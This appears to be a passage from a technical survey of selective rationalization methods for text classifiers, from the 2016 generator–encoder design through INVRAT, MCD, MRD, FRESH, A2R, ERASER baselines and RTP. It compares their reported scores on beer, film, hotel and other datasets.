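| Aspect | RNP: accuracy | INVRAT: accuracy | RNP: precision | INVRAT: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 77.7% | 81.3% | 13.5% | 58.0% |
| Aroma | 78.9% | 81.9% | 34.3% | 42.7% |
| Palate | 77.1% | 80.5% | 19.8% | 44.0% |

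Precision against topic labels is a good measure here because the failure is selecting text about the wrong topic. For appearance, RNP's precision was below the 18.5% expected from random selection, so it mostly selected text from other parts of the review. Its accuracy was only 3.6 points lower than INVRAT's, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

INVRAT also had higher precision than RNP with 10 and 30 words, though its lead on palate with 10 words was under five points. The three-player model from the previous section did little better than RNP on appearance, with a precision of 15.6% at 20 words. Its extra network penalises leaving evidence out of the rationale, but this doesn't help separate good evidence from evidence about another aspect.

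Chang and colleagues chose the best version of each model using validation reviews from the less correlated half of the data. This helped all three methods, but someone with only correlated reviews would not have such a validation set.

In a second experiment, Chang and colleagues inserted commas and full stops into IMDB film reviews so that the punctuation agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other. In the test reviews, the agreement fell to 10% and 30%. RNP selected the inserted punctuation in 78.2% of test reviews and was 72.3% accurate. INVRAT never selected it and was 87.1% accurate. This demonstrates the principle clearly, but the two environments differed in exactly the clue that the method had to reject.

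Suitable environments are hard to find in practice. The constraint does not exclude a misleading feature that is equally useful in every environment. Liu and colleagues object that dividing the data well requires knowing the misleading features in advance, and that unknown ones may remain. In the beer experiment, for example, the environments depended on ratings of the other aspects, the same extra information that the 2016 selection had needed.

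### Conditional independence

Liu and colleagues wanted a criterion that needs only the labels. They assume that the smell rating depends on the remarks about smell, and that taste is connected to that rating only through common causes such as the brand. If so, the taste remarks add no information about the rating once the smell remarks are known. In causal diagram terms, the smell remarks "d-separate" the rating from the rest of the review.

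The resulting criterion, minimum conditional dependence (MCD), looks for a rationale that makes the unselected words irrelevant. If $X$ is the full text, this means that $P(Y|Z)$ should equal $P(Y|X)$. Training works as follows:

1. The predictor learns to predict the label from full reviews and from rationales.
2. The generator learns to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, while the usual penalties keep the rationale short.

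The 2016 definition of sufficiency also compared the prediction from the rationale with that from the full text. Liu and colleagues prove that a rationale makes the remaining words irrelevant exactly when it includes all the direct causes of the label, provided the label does not influence the text.

However, the new criterion is closer to the old one than this suggests. Because the text determines the rationale, the average divergence is

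$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\left(P(Y|X)\,\|\,P(Y|Z)\right)\right] = H(Y|Z) - H(Y|X).$$

$H(Y|X)$ is constant for a given dataset, so minimising the divergence also minimises $H(Y|Z)$, which is the maximum mutual information criterion. With exact probabilities, the two criteria rank all rationales in the same order, so MCD would also favour the smell phrase in the invented palate example. Any advantage of MCD must therefore come from the training procedure, in which the predictor also learns from full reviews and the generator's target is a probability instead of a yes-or-no label.

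The causal assumption is also doubtful for beer reviews. Reviewers tasted a beer, then wrote both the text and the rating, so they did not base the palate rating on their own remarks about the palate. If a reviewer writes only "medium body" about the palate, the remarks on smell can still add information about the palate rating. Chang and colleagues also allow for a case that the proof excludes, in which a reviewer's rating of one aspect influences the overall verdict in the text.

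The training procedure seems to help. In the previous section's test with a planted code, MCD's F1 stayed between 61 and 63 at the three strongest settings, while RNP's fell from 43 to 9. But that test did not measure resistance to correlated aspects.

### Judging a rationale by what its removal changes

*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* instead proposes maximum remaining discrepancy (MRD), a criterion that removes the selected words and measures how much the prediction from the rest of the review differs from the prediction from the full review. The generator is trained to maximize this difference.

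Suppose the remarks on palate contain everything that the review reveals about the palate rating. Removing a remark on smell then leaves the rest of the review just as informative about the rating, as removing a full stop would. Under the old criterion, a generator that starts by selecting full stops can lower its loss by selecting smell remarks instead, and it may keep selecting them. Under MRD, it can lower its loss only by switching to the palate remarks.

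This differs from MCD but depends on the same assumption. In the invented example, removing the smell phrase leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty and removing the palate phrase leaves 0.469, so MRD would also select the smell phrase.

MRD also loses the 2016 guarantee that unselected words don't enter the encoder, because its predictor trains on full reviews and on reviews with the rationale removed, but never on the rationale alone. To keep that guarantee, a user would have to train another encoder on the finished rationales.

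The published F1 scores on correlated beer reviews, with about 10% of the words selected, are:

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP, as listed in the 2023 paper | 23.6 | 37.6 | 24.0 |
| RNP, as listed in the 2024 paper | 60.0 | 43.5 | 52.4 |
| INVRAT | 36.2 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
| MCD | 63.9 | 65.8 | 53.1 |
| MRD | 65.7 | 68.1 | 63.5 |

The first RNP row and the INVRAT row are copied from another paper, while the second RNP row appears to come from new runs. MCD's F1 is 28 to 40 points higher than in the copied RNP row. Its gain over the newer row is 3.9 points for appearance, 0.7 for palate and 22.3 for aroma. But RNP's aroma score has a standard deviation of 21.7 over five runs, so at least one run probably failed badly. MRD's lead over the newer RNP row is more consistent, at 5.7, 24.6 and 11.1 points.

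The newer RNP scores are higher than INVRAT's. In the 2024 runs on reviews without the 2016 filtering, RNP's precision for appearance was 79.2%, compared with 13.5% in the 2020 experiment with ten words. This doesn't refute the 2020 experiment, which used only reviews from the most correlated half, but training on ordinary reviews may be much less harmful than training on the most correlated ones.

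Huang and colleagues also use only labels. They train the classifier to produce similar internal features and outputs for the rationale and the full text. Their F1 scores are higher than INVRAT's published scores in eight of nine comparisons. But they say they prepared their data as in the 2019 work on class-wise rationales, which used de-correlated reviews. If they also used de-correlated reviews for this comparison, the easier training data could explain their higher scores.

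*Breaking Free from MMI* stops judging a rationale by how well it predicts the label. It argues that once a rationale makes the label fairly certain, more evidence barely lowers the loss. Raising the probability of the correct label from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers cross-entropy by 0.59, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers it by only 0.10. The paper instead looks for the parts of the input that the network can use, which it measures by the size of the vector in the network's final layer. This could help the generator find evidence that adds little to an already confident prediction. It is less clear why the method would exclude correlated words, since a network that has learned to predict palate from smell can use smell words too.

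### A correlation created by the selection

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* argues that a misleading correlation can appear even if the data contain none. The full-stop example in the previous section is one case of a general argument with four steps:

1. A pattern $T$, such as a full stop, is unrelated to the label in the data, so $P(Y|T) = P(Y)$.
2. The encoder does not learn from all occurrences of $T$, only from those that the generator $g$ selects. It therefore learns $P(Y|T,g)$, which can differ from $P(Y|T)$.
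3. Any chance imbalance in the selections therefore looks to the encoder like evidence about the label.
4. The generator can then lower the loss by increasing the imbalance.

Suppose half the reviews are positive and half negative, and the generator selects either a full stop or a comma from each. If it selects full stops from 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones, and commas from the rest, the encoder's lowest possible squared error is 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from guessing. The error falls to 0.09 at 90% and 10%, and to zero at 100% and 0%. The selected punctuation then predicts the label perfectly, although punctuation was unrelated to the label before selection. De-correlating the aspects would not prevent this.

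The paper's first test, in which an encoder learned from randomly selected words, supports the third step but not the fourth, as the previous section explained. In the second test, another generator, called an "attacker", is trained to select words that make the encoder predict the wrong label. If the encoder treats full stops as a sign of a positive review, the attacker only has to select full stops from negative reviews. The attacker succeeded very often against RNP. After the encoder was trained to give both labels a probability of 50% on the attacker's selections, the success rate fell to about 50%.

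The attacker could also succeed against RNP by selecting real praise from a negative review, so its high success rate does not prove that the selected patterns are meaningless. The drop to 50% is also partly expected, because the encoder is trained to give exactly that answer. For mixed reviews, the paper shows that if praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, an encoder trained this way still gives praise at least a 75% probability of being positive.

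The rationales themselves provide better evidence. On the de-correlated beer reviews, the A2I method raised the F1 of RNP's rationales by 0.9 to 9.0 points across nine settings, each run once.

### Extra information and tests on other data

| Method | Information needed besides the label | Data used in tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 selection of reviews | Ratings of the other aspects | Beer |
| INVRAT | Environments | Correlated beer, IMDB with planted punctuation |
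| MCD | None | Correlated and de-correlated beer, hotel service |
| MRD | None | Correlated beer, hotels |
| A2I | None | De-correlated beer, hotels, two sets of graphs |

A method that needs only labels is easier to use, but it can detect less. If remarks about smell predict the palate rating better than remarks about palate do, the labels can't show that the smell remarks are the wrong evidence. Comparing environments can reveal this if the relationship between smell and palate varies between them.

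The hotel results provide little evidence about correlated aspects, because Liu and colleagues describe the hotel data as having less of this correlation. With about 10% of the words selected, MRD also improved on RNP by only 3.0 points of F1 for location, 3.2 for service and 1.0 for cleanliness.

A2I is the only one of these methods with results outside text. On graphs, where the model selects nodes instead of words, it raised RNP's F1 from 36.4 to 40.0 on one dataset and from 43.2 to 44.6 on the other, though the second gain is smaller than the variation between runs. The methods for correlations already in the data were tested outside beer and hotel reviews only in the IMDB experiment, where the researchers added the correlation themselves.

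## Why did later work adopt the design, and what has it changed?

Most of the methods in the previous section keep the 2016 design, in which one network selects the rationale and another predicts the label from it, and change only the training. Other researchers have replaced nearly every remaining part, including the networks, the penalties and REINFORCE.

### What made the design reusable

The generator passes the encoder only the selected words, so researchers can replace either network without redesigning the other. In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) call the selection step a "neural-model agnostic interface". They use the same training method with BERT on film reviews and with vision transformers on small photographs. BERT is a transformer, a network that computes each word's vector by attending to all the other words. In each photograph, the generator selects from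 196 square patches instead of words. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, add that the predictor can be as complex as its designer likes, because it still receives only the extracted words.

The design also needs no training data with marked evidence. DeYoung and colleagues list this among its advantages, and it matters because many text collections have labels but few have marked evidence.

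The cost function is easy to change because each aim has its own term. In *Rationalizing Predictions by Adversarial Information Calibration*, Sha, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2023) object that the contiguity penalty treats all pairs of neighbouring words alike, so it can cause useless words to be selected just because they are next to informative ones. They replace it with a penalty based on a language model, which favours fluent phrases, and leave the rest of the selector and predictor largely unchanged.

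Lei and colleagues had released their code and data, and later researchers could test their own methods on the annotated beer reviews. Bastings and colleagues trained on 220,000 preprocessed reviews and could report their precision alongside the 2016 figures.

The design's weaknesses also attracted researchers, because they were parts that a new paper could try to improve. Yu and colleagues call models of this kind "notoriously hard to train", and Jain and colleagues complain that the 2016 method needs an extensive search for good penalty weights.

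### What the successors keep and replace

*Learning to Explain* (2018) introduced L2X, which uses a selector and a predictor to explain an already trained model. The predictor learns to reproduce that model's outputs from a fixed number of features (*Explainability as statistical inference*, 2022). If the original model gives a negative review an 80% chance of being positive, the predictor is trained to output 80% as well. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that L2X therefore trains a surrogate, or stand-in, for the original model. The surrogate receives only the selected features, but the original model received the full input, so the 2016 guarantee about unselected words does not apply to the original model.

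Bastings and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no draw for each word with a mask value that can also fall between 0 and 1. They draw a number between 0 and 1, stretch the range to −0.1 to 1.1, and then set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With the settings in their illustration, about 16% of draws become 0, 21% become 1 and the rest fall in between. Backpropagation can pass through these steps, so REINFORCE is no longer necessary. Compared with their version of the 2016 model at the same selection rates, precision rose from 94.8% to 98.1% for appearance, from 95.1% to 96.8% for smell and from 80.5% to 89.8% for palate.

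Jain and colleagues gave up joint training. In their method, FRESH, a classifier trained on full texts is used to score each word's importance, a simple rule keeps the highest-scoring words, and a new classifier is trained on those words alone. The selector gets no feedback from the final classifier, so the two cannot learn a code in which the choice of words signals the label. But the first classifier processes the whole text, so its scores could still reflect its own prediction. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to explain why FRESH selected a particular rationale.

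In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (2020), Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues select whole sentences and penalise selection probabilities that differ from a preferred rate. If that rate is 10%, the penalty is 1.76 for a sentence with a selection probability of 90% and 0.07 for one with a probability of 1%.

Yu and colleagues' method, A2R, adds a second predictor that uses soft attention over the full text. The generator learns from this predictor instead of the one that reads only the rationale. A penalty keeps the two predictors' outputs similar, and the finished model uses only the one that reads the rationale. To test whether A2R could recover from a bad start, they first trained the rationale predictor for ten epochs only on the opening sentence of each beer review, which usually describes appearance. They then trained the components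 jointly to predict palate. The 2016 design still selected the opening sentence in 63.9% of reviews and had an F1 of 5.5, while A2R selected it in 27.5% and had an F1 of 45.5. When the initial training lasted 20 epochs, both methods failed, with an F1 of 0.6.

Sha and colleagues add a different helper, a "guider" that solves the task from the full text. Training pushes the internal features of the selector and predictor to carry the same information as the guider's, which gives the selector a training signal about what it has missed. Dai and Goebel instead use a form of distillation, training a small model to imitate the selections and predictions of a larger one.

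| Successor | Keeps | Replaces or adds |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Explain* | Joint training of selector and predictor | Replaces true labels with a trained model's outputs, and the sparsity penalty with a fixed number of features |
| Bastings and colleagues | Joint training, penalties for length and switches | Replaces REINFORCE with partly continuous masks, and fixed penalty weights with a target rate |
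| Jain and colleagues | A predictor that reads only the rationale | Replaces joint training with separate steps |
| Paranjape and colleagues | Joint training from labels | Replaces words with sentences, and the sparsity penalty with a preferred rate |
| Yu and colleagues | A predictor that reads only the rationale | Adds a predictor with soft attention, which trains the generator |
| Sha and colleagues | Joint training of selector and predictor | Adds a full-text guider and replaces the contiguity penalty |
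| Dai and Goebel | Joint training of selector and predictor | Adds a larger model for the small one to imitate |

The three-player game, CAR, folded rationalization and invariant rationalization, all described earlier, belong to the same line of work.

### A baseline in ERASER

ERASER applied the design to tasks well beyond beer reviews. DeYoung and colleagues collected seven datasets with human-marked evidence and rebuilt the 2016 model as one of their baselines. They used BERT for both networks where they could. For the longest texts, they used LSTMs with pretrained GloVe word vectors, because BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model required too much computation.

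They trained one version on labels alone, as in 2016, and another that also learned from the human-marked evidence. The prediction scores below are for the first version, measured as accuracy for CoS-E and as F1 averaged over the classes for the other datasets. The last two columns give rationale F1.

| Dataset and task | Tokens per text | Prediction score | Rationale F1, labels alone | Rationale F1, with marked evidence |
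|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference: results of medical trials | 4,761 | 0.461 | 0 | 0 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions | 3,583 | 0.380 | 0 | 0 |
| Movie Reviews: sentiment | 774 | 0.920 | 0.322 | 0.285 |
| FEVER: checking claims | 327 | 0.718 | 0 | 0.234 |
| MultiRC: reading comprehension | 303 | 0.648 | 0 | 0.456 |
| CoS-E: common-sense questions | 28 | 0.476 | 0 | 0.331 |
| e-SNLI: whether one sentence follows from another | 16 | 0.903 | 0.379 | 0.692 |

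When trained on labels alone, the model selected none of the marked evidence in five of the seven datasets. DeYoung and colleagues attribute two of these failures, on MultiRC and CoS-E, to the REINFORCE-style training. Adding the marked evidence to training fixed three of the five failures but barely changed prediction scores. On MultiRC, for example, rationale F1 rose from 0 to 0.456, while the prediction score rose only from 0.648 to 0.655. This may be because the predictor got much of the information it needed from the question and proposed answer, which models for this task usually leave unmasked.

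Even on the film reviews, the model found hardly any of the right passages, though it found some of the right words. Its F1 was 0.012 on a stricter score, which counts a selected passage as correct only if its overlap with a marked passage exceeds half of the text that the two cover together.

Another baseline used one BERT to extract sentences and a second BERT to predict from them, and it was always trained on the marked evidence. It did much better than the 2016 design on FEVER, with a prediction score of 0.877 and a rationale F1 of 0.812, but worse on film reviews, with 0.860 and 0.145. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that the 2016 design benefits because it can select any words, while the other baseline has to select whole sentences.

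### What "RNP" now means in code

Papers that compare themselves with "RNP" rarely run the 2016 beer model. Dai and Goebel's basic model, before they add distillation, is a recent example of how researchers write the design today:

| Part | 2016 beer model | Dai and Goebel's version |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A rating from 0 to 1 | A class |
| Prediction loss | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
| Networks | Recurrent | Pretrained transformers |
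| Training the generator | REINFORCE | Straight-through Gumbel-softmax |
| Length | A cost for every selected word | Squared distance from a target length |
| Contiguity | A cost for every switch | None |

Straight-through Gumbel-softmax combines the two substitutes for REINFORCE mentioned earlier. Each word gets one noisy score for being selected and another for being left out, and the higher one decides its digit. If $d$ is the difference between the two scores, the program also computes a soft value

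$$s = \sigma(d/\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is a number called the temperature. Backpropagation then treats each digit as if it had been the soft value.

Dai and Goebel lower the temperature from 5 to 0.1 during training. At a temperature of 5, a word with $d = 1$, which the mask selects, has a soft value $s$ of 0.55, and a small change in $d$ changes $s$ by 0.05 times as much. At 0.1, $s$ is above 0.999 and the factor is below 0.001, so the gradient barely affects a word whose selection is already clear. But for a word exactly on the boundary, the factor rises from 0.05 to 2.5. Starting with a high temperature therefore avoids large, erratic updates, and ending with a low one brings the soft values closer to the zeros and ones that the predictor receives.

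Wu describes straight-through estimates as biased but notes that they work well in practice.

The target length changes what the model is trying to achieve. In 2016, leaving out a word always lowered the penalty for length. Jain and colleagues charge only for words beyond a set share of the text, and Dai and Goebel also charge for selecting too few. For a text of 256 tokens and a target of 10%, the penalties before weighting are:

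| Tokens selected | 2016: number selected | Jain and colleagues: share above target | Dai and Goebel: squared distance from 25.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 243 |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.095 | 595 |

The columns are in different units, so only the pattern within each column is meaningful. If ten words contain all the evidence in a film review, the 2016 penalty and the one used by Jain and colleagues let the model select only those ten. Dai and Goebel's penalty pushes it to select about 15 more. This makes it easier to compare models at equal length, but the model may select the extra words only to reach the target.

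Not every RNP fits this description. The version by Yu and colleagues predicts classes and keeps a fixed share of the text, but it still trains the generator with a REINFORCE-style gradient. Their comparison on the ERASER film reviews lists three implementations of the 2016 design, with rationale F1 scores of 13.9, 24.1 and, for the BERT version from ERASER, 32.2. The 18-point gap between the lowest and highest scores is larger than most improvements that new methods report.

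### Does the design work with pretrained transformers?

The design runs with transformers, but it usually predicts less accurately than a classifier that reads the full text, and sometimes training fails. Jain and colleagues rebuilt the 2016 model with BERT and compared it with FRESH on five datasets. They tried contiguous and scattered selections for both methods. For FRESH they also tried two ways of scoring words, one based on attention and one on gradients. The table gives the highest average F1 over five random seeds, which is the best of two results for the 2016 design and the best of four for FRESH:

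| Dataset | Selected | Full text | 2016 design | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Movie Reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The averages don't show how unreliable the 2016 design was. On SST, its scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 depending on the seed, while those of the FRESH version in the table stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. With a good seed, the older design could beat FRESH on this dataset.

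Jain and colleagues also found that the 2016 model tended to select either the whole text or nothing. To compare the methods fairly at equal length, they had to force its selections to a set length before making predictions. This may have put the model at a disadvantage, since its predictor could have learned from selections of other lengths.

People then classified 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC questions, seeing only the selected words. For film reviews, they were right 88% of the time with contiguous selections from the 2016 design and 92% with those from FRESH. But they were also right 84% of the time with random passages of the same length, because 30% of a film review usually reveals the reviewer's opinion wherever it comes from. On MultiRC, they were right 57% of the time with contiguous selections from the 2016 design, compared with 65% for random passages. Readability is a poor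 sign that a rationale contains the right evidence. In the film experiment, people found the contiguous selections from the 2016 design easiest to read, rating them 4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.82 for the human-marked evidence.

Paranjape and colleagues also used BERT for both networks. They found REINFORCE unstable and switched to Gumbel-softmax, then compared a target selection rate, which they preferred, with a 2016-style penalty on each selected sentence. On film reviews, the prediction F1 was 91.0 from the full text, 84.0 with the target rate and 78.6 with the 2016-style penalty. On BoolQ, the scores were 65.6, 65.2 and 62.5. Changing the length penalty alone recovered part of the lost F1 on film reviews and most of it on BoolQ. However, they tuned their models on agreement with human-marked evidence, so someone without such annotations might not find equally good settings.

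They also tested both penalties on the original task of predicting appearance ratings for beer. The mean squared error was 0.017 with either penalty, compared with 0.015 for BERT on full reviews. Agreement with the annotated sentences differed much more, at 52.3 with the preferred-rate penalty and 35.5 with the 2016-style penalty.

Smaller transformers have more difficulty learning to select rationales. Dai and Goebel argue that weak networks are more likely to get stuck because the generator and predictor depend on each other to learn. In one of their examples, a small BERT misclassified a film review because it selected criticism of a television adaptation instead of the verdict on the film. After learning from a larger model's selections, it classified the review correctly. They report significant improvements in accuracy for small models on text and images, but this method requires a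 larger model that already selects well.

### A classifier that reads the full text

Marc Brinner and Sina Zarrieß made the broadest comparison with transformers in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, which they presented in November 2024 and posted as a preprint in 2025. They used two datasets:

- The film review collection has 2,000 reviews with sentiment labels, and they tested against the fuller evidence annotations that ERASER added.
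- INAS has 954 titles and abstracts of papers on invasion biology, the study of species that spread in new places. The task is to decide which of ten hypotheses a paper addresses, and 750 of the samples have marked evidence.

Brinner and Zarrieß wrote their own transformer version of the 2016 design, which they call the two-player model. They tested it alongside the three-player model, CAR, A2R and a variant of A2R with added noise. They also tested methods that explain a standard classifier after training, including LIME and Shapley value sampling, which estimates each word's contribution by adding words in many random orders. All the models used BERT for the film reviews and a biomedical version of BERT for INAS.

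Their alternative, the rationalized transformer predictor (RTP), is a single network that reads the full text and outputs both a label and a set of importance scores for each class. Training works as follows:

1. The network learns to classify full texts in the ordinary way.
2. For the correct class, the program makes one altered text that keeps the words with high scores and another that removes them. It does this gradually, by blending each word's vector with an uninformative one.
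3. The same network classifies both altered texts.
4. The scores improve if the first text still leads to the correct label and the second does not.

The altered texts train only the importance scores. Because the network does not learn to classify these texts, the rationale cannot become a private code for the label.

The scores also tend to form passages, because each word has a strength and a width, and its strength spreads to its neighbours. At the width that training favours, a word passes on 72% of its strength to the next word, 26% to the one after that and 5% to the third. Brinner and Zarrieß chose this design because strengthening the usual contiguity penalty quickly made models select every word or none.

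The main results are below. Token F1 is rationale F1 averaged over 19 selection rates from 5% to 95%. Comprehensiveness is averaged over the same rates and uses the probability of the correct class.

| Method | Films: classification F1 | Films: token F1 | Films: comprehensiveness | INAS: classification F1 | INAS: token F1 | INAS: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier with LIME | 0.965 | 0.361 | 0.603 | 0.776 | 0.280 | 0.406 |
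| Standard classifier with Shapley values | 0.965 | 0.390 | 0.827 | 0.776 | 0.301 | 0.587 |
| Two-player model | 0.930 | 0.449 | 0.210 | 0.753 | 0.286 | 0.367 |
| Three-player model | 0.955 | 0.422 | 0.354 | 0.703 | 0.296 | 0.472 |
| A2R | 0.955 | 0.433 | 0.320 | 0.654 | 0.287 | 0.338 |
| RTP | 0.975 | 0.466 | 0.851 | 0.777 | 0.362 | 0.697 |
| Random scores | – | 0.326 | 0.238 | – | 0.255 | 0.191 |

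On film reviews, the two-player model's classification F1 was 3.5 points lower than the standard classifier's, which is about seven more mistakes on the 200 test reviews. Its rationales matched the human annotations better than those of the newer joint methods (the three-player model, CAR and both versions of A2R). On INAS, where a paper can address several hypotheses but the two-player model selects only one set of words, its token F1 was just three points above random.

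The film comprehensiveness scores do not show that removing the two-player model's rationales (0.210) did less damage than removing random words (0.238), because the two scores may come from different classifiers. Comprehensiveness depends on the classifier as well as on the words removed, and Brinner and Zarrieß do not say which classifier they used for the random words. It may have been the standard one rather than the two-player model's. Token F1 does not have this problem because it compares the selected words directly with the annotations.

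A low comprehensiveness score may partly reflect how the two-player predictor learned. It trained on short selections, so it may need only a few clues to predict confidently, and a long film review contains many. Its sufficiency scores, −0.024 on films and −0.052 on INAS, fit this explanation because they mean the predictor was slightly more confident in the correct class with the selected words than with the full text.

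RTP has the highest comprehensiveness on both datasets, but its training directly rewards a low probability for the correct class once the important words are removed, which is almost what comprehensiveness measures. Brinner and Zarrieß also used the human annotations of the validation texts to decide which epoch's model to keep, so the agreement scores are not entirely independent of human annotation. They attribute RTP's higher classification F1 to variation between training runs, not to an advantage over the standard classifier.

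RTP also loses the 2016 guarantee, because its label comes from the full text and any word may have affected it, however low that word's score. In return, the classifier it explains is as accurate as an ordinary one, and the explanation needs only one pass through the network, whereas Shapley value sampling needs hundreds.

### Large language models

Only a few papers from 2025 and 2026 connect the design with large language models, and none simply replaces the generator or the encoder with one. *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025) uses language models to produce artificial rationales. The model receives a text and a statement, such as that a trolleybus system has more than two urban routes, and is prompted to highlight the passages that support the statement. The paper considers 15 models with publicly available weights.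 The language model does the work of a human annotator and, unlike the generator, does not learn which words to select through a predictor's errors.

*Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) comes closer to the original sequence of steps. It prompts a language model to reason about a question and some passages, extract the relevant information, and then answer. But the model writes this information as "a coherent narrative" instead of using a mask to select words from the passages. The prompt also lets the model answer from its own knowledge if the passages don't help, so the answer need not be based on the extracted evidence.

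*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* compares its A2I method with a language model, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and reports that A2I did as well or better. A2I used GRUs and BERT, so a much smaller model trained for one task can compete with a general-purpose one at finding evidence. But that version of Llama was already a small model when it came out in 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how the design compares with the far stronger models available now.
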